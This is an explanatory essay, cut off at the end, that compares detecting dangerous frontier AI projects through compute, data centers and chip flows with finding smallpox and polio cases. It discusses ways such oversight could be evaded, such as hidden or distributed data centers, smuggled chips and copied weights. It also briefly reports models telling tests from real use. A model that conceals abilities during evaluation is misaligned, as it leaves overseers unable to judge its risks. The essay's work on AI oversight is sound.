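# Can dangerous AI development be seen from outside? A comparison with smallpox's visible cases

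## What the comparison claims and how to test it

Smallpox, a contagious viral disease, afflicted people for some three thousand years before the World Health Assembly declared it eradicated in 1980. Its symptoms were unusually visible. Medical Xpress (2018) describes thousands of tiny pox on victims' faces and hands, although some infants died before the rash broke out. Health workers could go from house to house, find the sick largely by looking at them, and vaccinate the people around them. This method, called surveillance and containment, was possible because nearly everyone who could pass on the disease had a rash that a neighbour would recognise.

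Some people who worry about artificial intelligence hope to contain it in a similar way. They are concerned about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and fear harms ranging from help with biological weapons to systems outside anyone's control. A government has to know that a dangerous project exists before it can stop it. Many proposals therefore rely on physical signatures, traces of AI development that outsiders can observe, such as a data center's cooling plant, its power draw or a shipment of several thousand chips. The comparison with smallpox is the claim that these traces can reveal dangerous AI projects as the rash revealed cases of the disease.

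The medical half of the argument is well supported. Dowdle, in *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*, summarised a 1997 workshop that named three main indicators of whether a disease can be eradicated. The first is an effective way to interrupt transmission. The second is practical diagnostic tools, sensitive and specific enough to detect infection that can lead to transmission, and simple enough for laboratories with very different resources to use. The third is that the germ depends on humans and has no other animal host. Detection is only one of the three, and the rash would have been of little use without a vaccine. Likewise, even a perfect sign of dangerous AI would not determine what anyone did about it. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi*, which also treats AI governance as a problem of detection, distinguishes past failures to detect a danger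 from past failures to act on a known one.

For the AI half, the clearest short statement comes from the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief of 2025. Its subject is compute, the computing work that goes into training or running a model, or the chips that can do that work. The board's scientists give five reasons for watching it:

- Compute is necessary. Frontier models need huge amounts for training, and the amount has roughly doubled every six months for a decade.
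- It is detectable, because the hardware fills large clusters and data centers, which makes it easier to monitor than data or algorithms.
- It is excludable, meaning that whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them.
- It is quantifiable. Inspectors can measure operations per second, memory and the connections between devices.
- It is concentrated. One company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips.

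The brief cites *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which had made much the same case at length a year earlier. The essay *Keep the Future Human* also centres its proposals on hardware, on the grounds that software spreads easily and costs almost nothing to copy.

The smallpox comparison holds only if compute is both necessary for dangerous AI development and detectable. Monitoring large data centers would miss a dangerous project that needed little compute, or one whose owners could hide a large data center. Excludability matters after detection, because a cloud company that can cut off a customer can impose something like a quarantine.

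The claim of detectability is also modest. "Easier to monitor than an algorithm" is a much weaker claim than "nearly every case shows it", because an algorithm is an idea that fits in an email. Sastry and colleagues go further and call AI supercomputers highly detectable, but they note that an owner might hide a data center underground or inside another industrial site, though nobody had yet demonstrated this for an AI supercomputer when they wrote. They also note that finding the building doesn't reveal which models run in it. The UN scientists add that a developer could rent capacity in another country, or smugglers could divert chips before anyone installs them.

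Nobody seems to have argued the smallpox comparison for AI at length. People who look for precedents usually look to technology and arms control. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) chose nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering because influential people were already proposing to borrow from how governments handled them. Sastry and colleagues compare compute with uranium in an appendix. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, belongs to the same treaty tradition. The uranium analogy is mostly about controlling an ingredient. The smallpox comparison is worth testing because it is about finding cases, and epidemiologists have exact measures of how well a sign identifies them.

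### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called its weight, that sets its strength. Engineers train the model's abilities rather than writing them by hand. In a training run, the network receives examples from a very large body of data, such as text, and produces an answer. A training algorithm then adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and the cycle repeats an enormous number of times. The result is a list of weights in a computer file that people can copy.

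Most of these calculations can run in parallel, and AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* explains that AI chips do parallel work far more efficiently than ordinary processors. The chips also have to exchange results as they go, so developers usually put thousands of them close together in a data center with fast networking, power and cooling. Sastry and colleagues warn that training spread over many sites, if it became practical, would weaken the case for detectability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey with more than 100 expert contributors, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

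Post-training is the further training of a model after its main training run, for example to make it follow instructions or reason through a mathematical problem. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that this stage typically takes much less compute than the main run. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training, and from extra compute when models are used, rather than from bigger models alone. A group that starts with a finished model, whether downloaded or stolen, skips the main run, so outside observers can't detect the group by looking for that run.

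After training, the developer runs the model, which is called inference. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a single copy may need only a few dozen chips. Serving millions of users takes far more, which is why most AI compute goes to inference. A large AI data center looks the same from outside whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

Arguments about what outsiders can see often use the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation on a chip. Analysts measure a training run by its total FLOP and a chip by how many it can do per second. An American executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, required developers to report models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Sastry and colleagues knew of no public model above that threshold in early 2024. The largest runs had probably crossed it by 2025, according to a summary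 of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* on the legal blog Inside Privacy.

A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, would take about 58 days to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations at theoretical top speed. The processing rating that AI 2027 quotes for the chip works out to about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at 16-bit precision, or 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> for the whole cluster. Real clusters run below top speed, so they would take longer. Sastry and colleagues estimate that such a cluster would draw a little over 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling, based on Nvidia's figure of 10.2 kilowatts for a unit of eight chips.

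Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, by the research group Epoch AI, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit does not directly measure electricity use. Ten thousand actual H100s draw some 10 megawatts or more, but newer chips that do more work per watt draw less power for the same capacity and so are less visible on the power grid.

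World capacity had already passed 15 million H100-equivalents when Epoch AI published *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The 20,000-chip cluster is about 1/750 of that. The largest sites, meanwhile, are growing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that, if past growth continues, the leading machine of 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts. How easy "AI development" is to see may depend a good deal on whether one means a 20,000-chip cluster or one of the largest sites.

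### What counts as a case

Testing the comparison requires a definition of a case that doesn't depend on the visible sign. A person has smallpox if the virus has infected them, whether or not anyone has looked at their skin, and the rash is only evidence of the disease. The definition of a dangerous AI project would be circular if it relied on a compute threshold, which is an amount of training compute or chip capacity above which a rule applies. Every dangerous project would then use a large amount of compute by definition.

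So the definition of a case has to refer to what a model can do, or to what it and its users do. A model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon would be a case whatever its size. The 2023 executive order partly allowed for this by setting a reporting threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousand times lower than for other models. The definition also doesn't require secrecy. A covert project is AI development that people deliberately hide from those who would restrict it, but a well-known company could also build something dangerous.

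### Four measures

**Sensitivity** is the share of real cases that show the sign. If a smoke alarm sounds in 95 of every 100 house fires, its sensitivity is 95%. For AI, sensitivity is the share of dangerous projects that use a large amount of compute, multiplied by the share of those whose compute outsiders notice. If each share were 90%, a figure chosen only to illustrate the arithmetic, outsiders watching compute would see 81% of dangerous projects and miss about one in five. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* raises the risk of such misses as an objection to a plan under which states would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. It argues that the United States and China cannot observe each other's development reliably enough to know when to act.

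A sign that appears in every dangerous case is still useless if it also appears in every harmless one. **Specificity** is the share of harmless cases that do not show the sign. Suppose a smoke alarm stays quiet for 95 of every 100 pieces of burnt toast. A household that burns toast a hundred times a year would get five false alarms a year and perhaps one fire in a lifetime, so someone would eventually disable the alarm. The rarer the danger, the more specific the sign has to be. A data center is not a specific sign of dangerous AI, because data centers also do a lot of harmless work, such as web search and translation, and most host ordinary computing alongside any AI. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, argues for a treaty but concedes that inspectors would struggle to tell benign AI from dangerous AI.

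**Timing** is about whether the sign appears before the harm can spread. Even a reliable sign is little help if it comes too late. A big data center is visible early, since its builders need permits and a power supply before they can train anything. The model's abilities become clear much later, sometimes only in post-training or in use. A model can also spread very fast, because nobody can recall the weights once a developer has published them. The relevant interval is the time between when an outsider could first recognise the danger and when the model can do harm or someone can copy it.

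The last measure is **who can see** each sign of AI development. Anyone with a satellite picture may spot a data center, while a state can demand sales records or a report on a training run. Other facts stay with the developer. Before the 2023 order, according to Sastry and colleagues, only the companies knew the details of their frontier training runs, and the American government typically learned of a new model when the public did.

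A villager could report a case of smallpox, but even an AI developer may have trouble seeing whether its model is dangerous. The UN scientists say that developers have difficulty verifying many properties of frontier models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use, which could let a dangerous ability go unnoticed before release.

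## Smallpox: a visible rash and the searches it made possible

A person with smallpox became infectious at about the time the rash became visible to neighbours. *Smallpox and Its Eradication* (1988), the World Health Organization's history of the eradication campaign by Fenner, Henderson and colleagues, gives the fullest account of how this worked. Henderson headed the WHO's smallpox unit, so the book is partly a participant's account, but it is frank about how many cases the campaign missed.

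### From infection to scars

The virus usually entered through the nose or mouth, in droplets from a patient within talking distance. According to the book's chapter *The Epidemiology of Smallpox*, the infected person felt well for 10 to 14 days, or rarely for as few as 7 or as many as 19. People gave off little or no virus during this incubation period. A fever followed that put most unvaccinated patients to bed, and the rash appeared two or three days later.

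Sores appeared in the mouth and throat as well as on the skin. The lining of the mouth has no tough outer layer, so those sores broke open almost at once and released virus into the saliva. In Calcutta, Sarkar and colleagues found virus in all 76 throat swabs taken between the second and sixth days of illness, but in only 21 of 40 taken between the tenth and thirteenth. The amount of virus peaked just after the rash appeared. The scabs that formed later also held a lot of virus, but dried pus trapped it, and people seldom caught the disease from them.

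| Stage | Usual timing | What others could see | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incubation | 10 to 14 days after infection | Nothing | Almost none |
| Fever | The next 2 or 3 days | A feverish person, usually in bed | Very low |
| Early rash | First week of rash | Spots, then blisters, mostly on the face, arms and legs | Highest |
| Late rash | Second week of rash | Pustules | Falling quickly |
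| Scabs | From about the 15th day of rash | Scabs, until the last one dropped off | Low |
| Recovery | Years afterwards | Pockmarks on many survivors | None |

The rash's timing was close to ideal for finding cases. Mack and colleagues looked in rural Pakistan for infections passed on during the fever stage, before the rash appeared, and found no significant number.

Patients with a dense rash also tended to have many sores in the mouth, and they gave off more virus. The cases that were hardest to spot were therefore usually the least infectious. But a person with a mild case might feel well enough to walk about and so infect more people. In Yugoslavia in 1972, two such patients, whose smallpox went unrecognised, infected 11 and 16 people. Variola minor, a form that killed about 1% of patients rather than the 20% or more common in Asia, also often left people well enough to walk about. This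 partly explains why it outlasted the severe form in Brazil, Britain and the United States.

Some very severe cases were also hard to recognise. About 3% of the 6,942 hospital patients in a series from Madras had haemorrhagic smallpox, which caused bleeding into the skin and from other parts of the body. Doctors in countries that had eliminated smallpox sometimes missed this form in a traveller, and outbreaks followed.

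Survivors often kept pockmarks for years, so surveyors could count cases long after an outbreak, including those that officials had left out of their reports. They counted anyone with at least five round, sunken scars on the face, each a millimetre or more across. Foster used this method in the Nigerian city of Kano, where a sample survey found pockmarks on 3.7% of children under 15, or about 8,250 of the city's 223,000. Only 55% of children who survived smallpox kept their scars, so about 15,000 must have had it and lived. Since 13% of child patients died, there were about 17,250 cases among children. Children made up half of all patients, so the total was about 34,500 cases over fifteen years. The authorities had recorded 2,805, or 8.1% of that. In rural Nigeria, the same method put the recorded share at 1.3%.

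### Infections without a rash

*Smallpox* (Breman, 2021), a short history of the eradication, includes a table of the disease's main features that lists "None" for "asymptomatic carriers". This is wrong if it means that no one could be infected without showing symptoms.

Some vaccinated people who had been near a smallpox patient had a sudden fever of about 39 °C and a headache, but recovered within two days and never developed a rash. *Clinical Features*, another chapter of the WHO history, gives the evidence that this was smallpox. Blood tests showed a rise in antibodies, proteins the immune system makes against a particular germ, and laboratories occasionally grew the virus from these patients' throats. J. H. S. Gear, a doctor in South Africa who had been vaccinated many times, described his own case from an epidemic that began in 1943. A patient coughed in his face, and 12 days later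 he had a high fever and only two blisters, one on an ankle and one on a wrist.

Kempe and colleagues (1969) studied 55 people who had lived in close contact with a smallpox patient in the family. Twenty-one developed conjunctivitis, an inflammation of the eye, and no other illness. The researchers recovered smallpox virus from the eyes of 12 of them, more than a fifth of all the contacts. Four of the 12 also had antibody rises consistent with a recent infection.

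The largest study that *Clinical Features* describes is by Heiner and colleagues (1971), conducted in West Pakistan in 1968 and 1969. They tested the antibodies of 143 healthy people who had shared a household or compound with a smallpox patient, and compared them with those of 62 people from the same villages who had not been in such close contact. Because vaccination also produces antibodies, they relied partly on complement-fixing antibodies, which fade fairly quickly, and left out anyone vaccinated in the previous nine months.

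Of the contacts, 54.5% had high levels of these antibodies, compared with 6.5% of the comparison group. A second kind of antibody test gave 49.0% and 11.3%. To check whether earlier vaccinations could explain the difference, the team also tested people vaccinated every year and people last vaccinated at least five years earlier. Only 8.1% and 10.0% of them, respectively, had high levels on the first test.

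Roughly half of the vaccinated people who lived alongside a patient had therefore caught the virus without anyone noticing. In the same study, only 3.2% of vaccinated contacts had visible smallpox, against 68.8% of unvaccinated ones. On these rough figures, vaccinated contacts had about fourteen unnoticed infections for every visible one. Some of these unnoticed infections probably caused a few spots or a brief fever that people mistook for malaria. Even so, looking for the rash would have found fewer than 10% of the infections in this group.

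Epidemiologists traced the great majority of smallpox cases to close contact with a patient who had an obvious rash, usually in its first week. Sarkar and colleagues also found virus in the throats of about 10% of patients' household contacts. Only about one in ten of these carriers later fell ill, but the researchers warned against assuming that the rest were harmless. *The Epidemiology of Smallpox* accepts that an occasional infection may have come from someone without symptoms.

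Household studies in Pakistan support the same conclusion. Of the 390 people who lived with an unvaccinated patient, 83 (21.3%) caught smallpox, compared with 3 of the 52 (5.8%) who lived with a vaccinated patient. The second group is small, but if mild, visible cases were much less infectious than full ones, infections with no sores were probably even less infectious.

The best evidence that people without symptoms rarely spread smallpox is that eradication worked. Health workers could isolate only the patients they recognised. If symptomless people had spread the disease in any numbers, new outbreaks would have kept appearing with no known source. The workers also vaccinated everyone around each patient, which would have stopped some unseen chains of infection without their knowing it. This weakens the argument, but a large hidden source is still unlikely. Infections without a rash did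 occur, and may have been common among vaccinated people, but those infected this way rarely passed the disease on. Most polio infections, by contrast, cause no symptoms and can still spread.

The indicator that Dowdle's workshop set for eradication requires a way to detect infection that can lead to transmission. A sign can meet it while missing most infections, as long as it finds nearly all of those that can be passed on.

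### Visible but unreported

Roughly 10 to 15 million people caught smallpox in 1967, when the WHO began its intensified campaign. *The Epidemiology of Smallpox* estimates that governments reported perhaps 1–2% of these cases, although nearly every patient had neighbours who could recognise the disease.

Weak health services account for much of the gap, but officials also had reasons not to report cases. In the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, the director of health services transferred many officers to hardship posts for reporting large numbers of cases, on the grounds that cases proved a failure to vaccinate. Until late 1971, the national system also counted a missing report as zero cases. After that, each health centre had to send a figure every week, even if it was zero. According to *Smallpox and Its Eradication*, officials who had been comfortable sending nothing found it harder to write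 down a false number.

Families also hid patients. *India and the Himalayan Area*, the chapter on the Indian campaign, mentions religious objections to vaccination and the fear that health workers would take the patient to hospital. Beggars with smallpox refused isolation because they and their families lived on what they collected each day. Stephen Jones, an American epidemiologist, rented a house and bought rice for one of these families, against instructions, and sent in a bill for 1,800 rupees. His superiors decided to pay it themselves, and supporting such families later became official practice.

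Yet people who hid the disease from officials often made it known to their neighbours. In many parts of India, families hung neem branches over the front door when someone inside had smallpox. Villagers also gave thanks for recoveries at temples of the goddess Sitala mata. Search teams learned to look for the branches and to question visitors at the temples.

In the autumn of 1973 India began to search for smallpox cases instead of waiting for reports. Each searcher covered one village or one section of a city a day, carrying the WHO's smallpox recognition card, which showed the rash. The searcher asked village leaders, watchmen, teachers, schoolchildren and people in tea-shops whether they had seen anything like it in the past two months. At first searchers called at only two or three houses in each of four parts of a village and in its poorest section, although these are often described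 as house-to-house searches. A year later, searchers began going house to house every two weeks in towns with active outbreaks.

The first October search shocked the people who had organised it.

| State | Cases reported in the week before | Cases reported in August and September 1973 | Cases found in the October search | Outbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uttar Pradesh | 354 | 1,398 | 5,989 | 1,525 |
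| Bihar | 134 | 1,144 | 3,826 | 614 |

The searchers had asked about two months of illness, and they found about four times as many cases as the official figures for August and September. The usual comparison is with the week before, which overstates the increase at about twentyfold because it sets two months of cases against one week's. Later checks showed that searchers had skipped whole areas, so they also missed some cases. Only 1.3% of the villages in Uttar Pradesh and 0.9% of those in Bihar had outbreaks, so a searcher could work for weeks without seeing one.

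When teams in West Bengal found only 75 cases in September, nobody knew whether smallpox was rare there or the teams had searched badly. Supervisors learned to re-check the villages that were hardest to reach, assuming that searchers who had covered those properly had probably covered the rest. A wider search in October found infection in only 143 of the state's 38,000 villages and 137 towns, which made the low count more believable.

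Rewards gave people a reason to report smallpox. Five southern Indian states began offering 10 to 25 rupees after officials suppressed reports and a large outbreak followed in 1972. Some states raised the reward to 50 rupees in early 1974, but this had little effect at first because few people had heard of it. In October 1974 the campaign decided to offer a reward throughout India for news of any unreported outbreak with a recent case.

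The rash also produced false alarms. Breman names chickenpox as the most common source of confusion, especially in adults, who can have severe cases. A trained person can check for differences between the two rashes. Smallpox sores were densest on the face and limbs and were all at the same stage at any one time, whereas a chickenpox rash is concentrated on the trunk. Searchers therefore only reported suspected cases, and a doctor from the nearest health centre made the diagnosis. Once outbreaks had become rare, laboratories also tested for the virus. Staff recorded each report of a possible case in a rumor register so that somebody could follow it up. The campaign relied on these checks, rather than on the initial reports, to rule out false alarms. Checking a villager's report took few resources, so the campaign could invite reports even though a great many would be mistaken.

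Better detection made the campaign look like a failure. India recorded 88,114 cases in 1973, the most since 1958, and 188,003 in 1974. By July 1974 the health minister was answering questions in the Parliament of India (1974) about a reported 36,000 deaths, most of them in Bihar. Programme staff repeatedly attributed much of the increase to more complete reporting. Many people did not believe them, and the staff were only partly right, because Bihar was also having a severe epidemic.

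### Surveillance and containment

Finding a patient started a procedure that Breman and *India and the Himalayan Area* describe in some detail. Its developed form was roughly as follows.

1. A search, a rumor or a report from another district led a team to a suspected case, and a doctor confirmed it.
2. The team isolated the patient at or near home. It brought food and hired a guard to stay day and night until the scabs had fallen off.
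3. Workers listed everyone the patient had met since falling ill, and vaccinated them.
4. They then mapped and vaccinated the surrounding houses, and residents of other villages within 5 kilometres.
5. Investigators looked for the source. Each patient must have been face to face with another patient some 7 to 17 days before falling ill, so an unexplained case meant that there was an undiscovered outbreak somewhere. They alerted the places where the patient had been, by telegram or telephone.
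6. The village stayed on a list of pending outbreaks until four weeks after its last case, later six, and came off only after another search.

Smallpox's long incubation period made it practical to search for outbreaks and contain them. The campaign aimed to find 75% of outbreaks within 14 days of the first case, and to have no new cases in an outbreak more than 17 days after finding it. A germ that passed from person to person in two or three days would have spread too fast for this schedule.

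Tracing could also expose a source that the local authorities had missed. In the spring of 1974, reports from other districts and states began to identify Jamshedpur, a steel town in Bihar, as the place where their patients had caught smallpox. Seasonal workers there became feverish, went home, and broke out in the rash hundreds of kilometres away. The city had 15 separate health units, but nobody was responsible for reporting cases among its migrants. A search in May found 1,479 cases in the city and 726 in nearby villages. By then the epidemic had already caused many of its eventual 300 outbreaks in 11 other states and Nepal.

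Bihar also showed that finding outbreaks wasn't enough to contain them. In early May 1974 the state listed 4,921 active outbreaks. There were too few teams to visit more than a small share of them, and the rules called for vaccination in only the nearest 20 to 30 houses. Many people were out in the fields when the vaccinators came, and others hid. State officials wanted to give up on containment and vaccinate everyone. At a meeting in June, an Indian doctor pointed out that when a house in his village caught fire, people put water on that house and not on all the others. The minister let the programme continue containment for one more month.

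From August, teams used a containment book for each outbreak. It listed every person in the nearest 500 houses, or 1,000 in a town, and the team had to keep returning until it had vaccinated them all. With more staff and money from Sweden, the number of pending outbreaks in India fell from 6,401 at the end of June 1974 to 285 at the end of December. A year after the peak summer, 2 were pending. The monsoon always slowed smallpox, so some of the early decline was seasonal, but this time the disease did not return in the spring. India's last recorded patient developed a rash on May 24, 1975, according to Brilliant's *Management of Smallpox Eradication in India*.

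Visibility was only one of the things that made this possible:

- There was a good vaccine. One given within the previous five years usually prevented the disease completely, and freeze-dried supplies survived tropical heat.
- No animal carried the virus in the wild. An earlier plan to eradicate yellow fever had collapsed when researchers found that forest monkeys carried it.
- Smallpox spread slowly, mostly to people in the same household. Patients often travelled on crowded Indian trains and buses, yet fellow passengers very rarely caught it.
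- People who recovered got rid of the virus and did not become infectious again, as people who have had chickenpox can.

### Two years without a case

An international commission would certify a country as free of smallpox only after at least two years in which people kept looking for cases and found none. Most infected people fell ill within about three weeks of exposure, so an unnoticed chain lasting two years would have had to pass through more than thirty people in a row. The rash made it very unlikely that all of them would be missed. As a second check, national surveys in India in 1977 examined 271,897 preschool children for pockmarks and found none.

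Natural transmission of smallpox ended in Somalia in October 1977. A global commission reviewed the evidence from 200 countries, and in May 1980 the World Health Assembly accepted its conclusion that the disease had been eradicated.

The two-year rule depended on the virus surviving only in people, but the virus could also survive outside them. *Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox*, a chapter of the WHO history, describes outbreaks in northern China in the 1960s, the first about six years after the area's last reported case. The probable source was variolators, practitioners who gave healthy people material from smallpox sores in the hope of causing a mild, protective infection. They kept scabs with honey in sealed jars and infected members of their own families each year to keep the material potent. The WHO heard about these outbreaks only in 1984, four years after declaring the world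 free of smallpox.

### Virus without a patient

The WHO's experts deliberately defined eradication as the end of the illness, and laboratories still held the virus in freezers. A searcher with a picture card cannot find a frozen sample, because it gives no outward sign of what it is. A copied file of model weights is more like such a sample than like a patient, since it can sit on a disk unnoticed until someone runs it.

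The last known smallpox outbreak came from a laboratory and infected two people in Birmingham, England, in August and September 1978, ten months after the last natural case, in Somalia. Breman states that the virus travelled through ducts from a laboratory to a photographer's office above. *The Epidemiology of Smallpox* gives airborne spread from a laboratory only as the suspected cause.

Even specialists could not always tell where the virus in their samples had come from. Between 1964 and 1975, laboratories in the Netherlands and Moscow reported viruses very like smallpox in monkey cells and the tissues of wild animals. If the reports were right, smallpox might have an animal host after all. DNA comparisons later indicated that the viruses were smallpox virus itself, which had most likely contaminated the laboratories' samples.

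The WHO asked laboratories to destroy their remaining stocks of the virus or hand them over. The number of laboratories known to hold it fell from 76 to 6 by May 1980, and Breman counts two today, one in Atlanta and one in Novosibirsk. These totals include only declared stocks. *Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox* had warned that samples might remain in the freezer of any laboratory that had ever worked with the virus, or that a government might secretly keep some for use as a weapon. In 2014, vials of smallpox virus turned up at the National Institutes of Health in the United States, 34 years after the disease was officially eradicated.

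## Polio: what happens when most infections show nothing

Polio spreads mainly through people who do not know they are carrying it. A searcher with a picture card could find smallpox by its rash, but would miss nearly all of these people. The virus enters through the mouth and multiplies in the throat and gut. Infected people pass it on in saliva and, especially where sanitation is poor, in stool, which can contain the virus for up to six weeks. In a small minority, it also reaches the spinal cord or brain stem and destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles.

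Estivariz, Link-Gelles and Shimabukuro (2021), in *Chapter 18*, the polio chapter of a handbook from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), give these figures for infected children:

| Course of the infection | Share of infections | What the family sees |
|---|---|---|
| No symptoms | About 70% | Nothing |
| Minor illness | About 24% | Low fever and sore throat, gone within a week |
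| Meningitis without paralysis | 1–5% | Stiff neck and headache, then full recovery |
| Paralysis | Under 1% | Limp, weak limbs, often for life |

The minor illness looks like many other childhood infections, so families have little reason to ask for a laboratory test. In practice the visible sign of polio is paralysis, which occurs in fewer than 1% of infections.

The share of infections that cause paralysis varies among the three types of poliovirus. The *Factsheet about poliomyelitis* from the European Union's disease control agency (ECDC) puts it at one in 200 for type 1, the only type still circulating in its wild form, and at fewer than one in 1,000 for the other two. Before the vaccine, the United States recorded between 2,000 and 57,000 cases a year. *Unraveling the Transmission Ecology of Polio* estimates from those records that infections often exceeded a million.

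### Why a ring around each case fails

For every child paralysed by type 1 poliovirus, there are on average about 199 other infections, and the first paralysis in an outbreak can come much later than the 200th infection. *Has Wild Poliovirus Been Eliminated from Nigeria?* assumes that each infection of a person without immunity has an independent 1-in-200 chance of causing paralysis. On that assumption, there is a 61% chance that none of the first 100 infections causes paralysis, and one outbreak in ten would reach about 460 infections without a case of paralysis.

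Infections can reach such numbers quickly. *The final stages of the global eradication of poliomyelitis* (Grassly, 2013) estimates that where stool contaminates the surroundings and the water, one infected person may infect 10 to 15 others if nobody is immune. At 10 each, two rounds of transmission bring the total to 111 people, including the first, and a third brings it to 1,111. Paralysis takes one to three weeks to appear after infection, so the virus has spread further by the time a doctor sees the patient.

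A team could vaccinate everyone around a paralysed child, as smallpox teams did around each case, but nearly all the unprotected people in the household would already have caught the virus. Most of the other infections would be in houses, and perhaps towns, with no sick person to draw the team there.

The team also could not easily trace the source, because the person who infected the child had probably felt well. Investigators met this problem in Jerusalem after an unvaccinated adolescent became paralysed in December 2024. *Early detection of a circulating pre-vaccine-derived poliovirus type 1 (pre-VDPV1) variant* reports that they looked hard for a recently vaccinated person who might have passed on the weakened virus in the oral vaccine, but found nobody. Seven close contacts tested negative. The investigators turned to the country's sewage records instead.

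The polio vaccines are also less suited to ring vaccination than the smallpox vaccine was. The injected vaccine, which contains killed virus, prevents paralysis very well, but people who have had it can still carry the virus in the gut and pass it on. The oral vaccine, which contains weakened live virus, is better at stopping transmission but can take many doses to work. Grassly cites an estimate that in Uttar Pradesh one dose of the standard version protected only 9% of children against types 1 and 3. By the time northern India got rid of polio, with the help of improved versions, children under five had received 19 doses on average.

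Because most polio infections show no symptoms, the eradication programme launched in 1988 set out to vaccinate every young child, whether or not anyone nearby was ill. *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing in Emerging Epidemics* describes a general trade-off in which measures aimed only at observed cases use resources efficiently but often fail, while measures aimed at everyone usually work but cost a great deal. Vaccinating every young child has come close to eradicating polio. The disease paralysed an estimated 350,000 people in 1988, and countries reported 99 cases from wild virus in 2024.

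### How much hidden spread is too much

Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, worked out how much unseen transmission a disease can have before isolating the sick stops working. They wrote after the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease that health authorities had contained without a vaccine. Their model of isolation uses three quantities:

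- R<sub>0</sub>, the basic reproduction number, is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune.
- θ (theta) is the share of that transmission which happens before symptoms appear, or from people who never have any.
- ε (epsilon) is the share of the remaining transmission that isolation prevents.

Isolation cannot touch the hidden part, R<sub>0</sub> × θ. Of the visible part, R<sub>0</sub> × (1 − θ), a fraction 1 − ε gets through. Adding the two gives the number of people each infected person still infects:

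R = R<sub>0</sub> × θ + R<sub>0</sub> × (1 − θ) × (1 − ε) = R<sub>0</sub> × (1 − ε × (1 − θ))

An outbreak shrinks when R is below 1. If isolation is immediate and perfect, ε is 1 and the formula reduces to R<sub>0</sub> × θ, so θ has to be less than 1/R<sub>0</sub>. That means each person must infect, on average, fewer than one other before anyone can see that they are ill. For a disease with an R<sub>0</sub> of 5, θ must be below 20%.

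| Transmission from visibly ill people that isolation prevents | R when θ = 0.1 | R when θ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 2.30 |
| 75% | 1.63 | 2.75 |

If a tenth of transmission is hidden, the authorities can stop the outbreak only if isolation prevents at least 89% of visible transmission. If four-tenths is hidden, the outbreak doubles in each round even if they isolate every patient the moment symptoms appear. Better hospitals or more obedient patients cannot help then, because all the remaining transmission comes from people who look healthy.

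Fraser and colleagues then estimated R<sub>0</sub> and θ for four diseases from published studies. The fourth column below gives the product of the two, which is the average number of people each infected person would still infect under perfect isolation.

| Disease | R<sub>0</sub> | θ | R with perfect isolation | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2–4 | Under 11% | Under 0.44 | Effective isolation is enough |
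| Smallpox | 4–10 | 0–20% | 0–2 | Isolation and contact tracing together are enough |
| Pandemic influenza | Under 21, no lower bound | 30–50% | Up to about 10 | Very hard to control even with both |
| HIV | Above 1, up to about 5 | Above 80% | 0.8–5 | Both would have done little in the early epidemic |

Even smallpox could exceed the limit. At the top of both ranges, each patient would still infect two others even with perfect isolation, so health workers would also have to find and quarantine contacts before they became infectious. The smallpox figures come from one Nigerian outbreak, with the rash treated as the first symptom. θ would be lower if patients stayed at home once the earlier fever began. Unnoticed infections among vaccinated people add little to θ, which measures transmission, because these people seldom passed the virus on.

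The paper gives no θ for polio, but Estivariz and her co-authors state that people with inapparent infections transmit the virus most often, which suggests a θ above 50%. With an R<sub>0</sub> of 10, the limit on θ would be 10%, and even if every visibly ill person were isolated, each infected person would still infect at least five others on average. If people act only on paralysis, and all infected people are about equally infectious, θ is above 99% and isolation prevents almost no transmission.

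The model assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, although a few people caused a large share of SARS infections. Its estimates also describe a best case, with no delay between symptoms and isolation. During the Hong Kong outbreak, patients continued to take two days or more to reach hospital, and any such delay has the same effect as a higher θ.

R<sub>0</sub> has no obvious counterpart in AI development, since one dangerous project does not usually cause another. The distinction behind θ is still useful, because the value of a sign depends on how much of the harm could come from the projects it misses. A sign that misses many projects may be good enough if those projects can do little harm.

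### Looking for the virus in sewage

The main system for finding polio still starts with paralysis. Doctors report any child whose limbs suddenly go limp, and a laboratory tests the child's stool. Few children without polio become paralysed, but polio is now so rare that almost all the reports are false alarms. In the first 32 weeks of 2026, Afghanistan investigated 4,325 cases of paralysis and confirmed 19 as wild polio, according to WHO figures in Khaama Press' *Afghanistan Records 4 New Polio Cases as 2026 Total Rises to 19* (2026).

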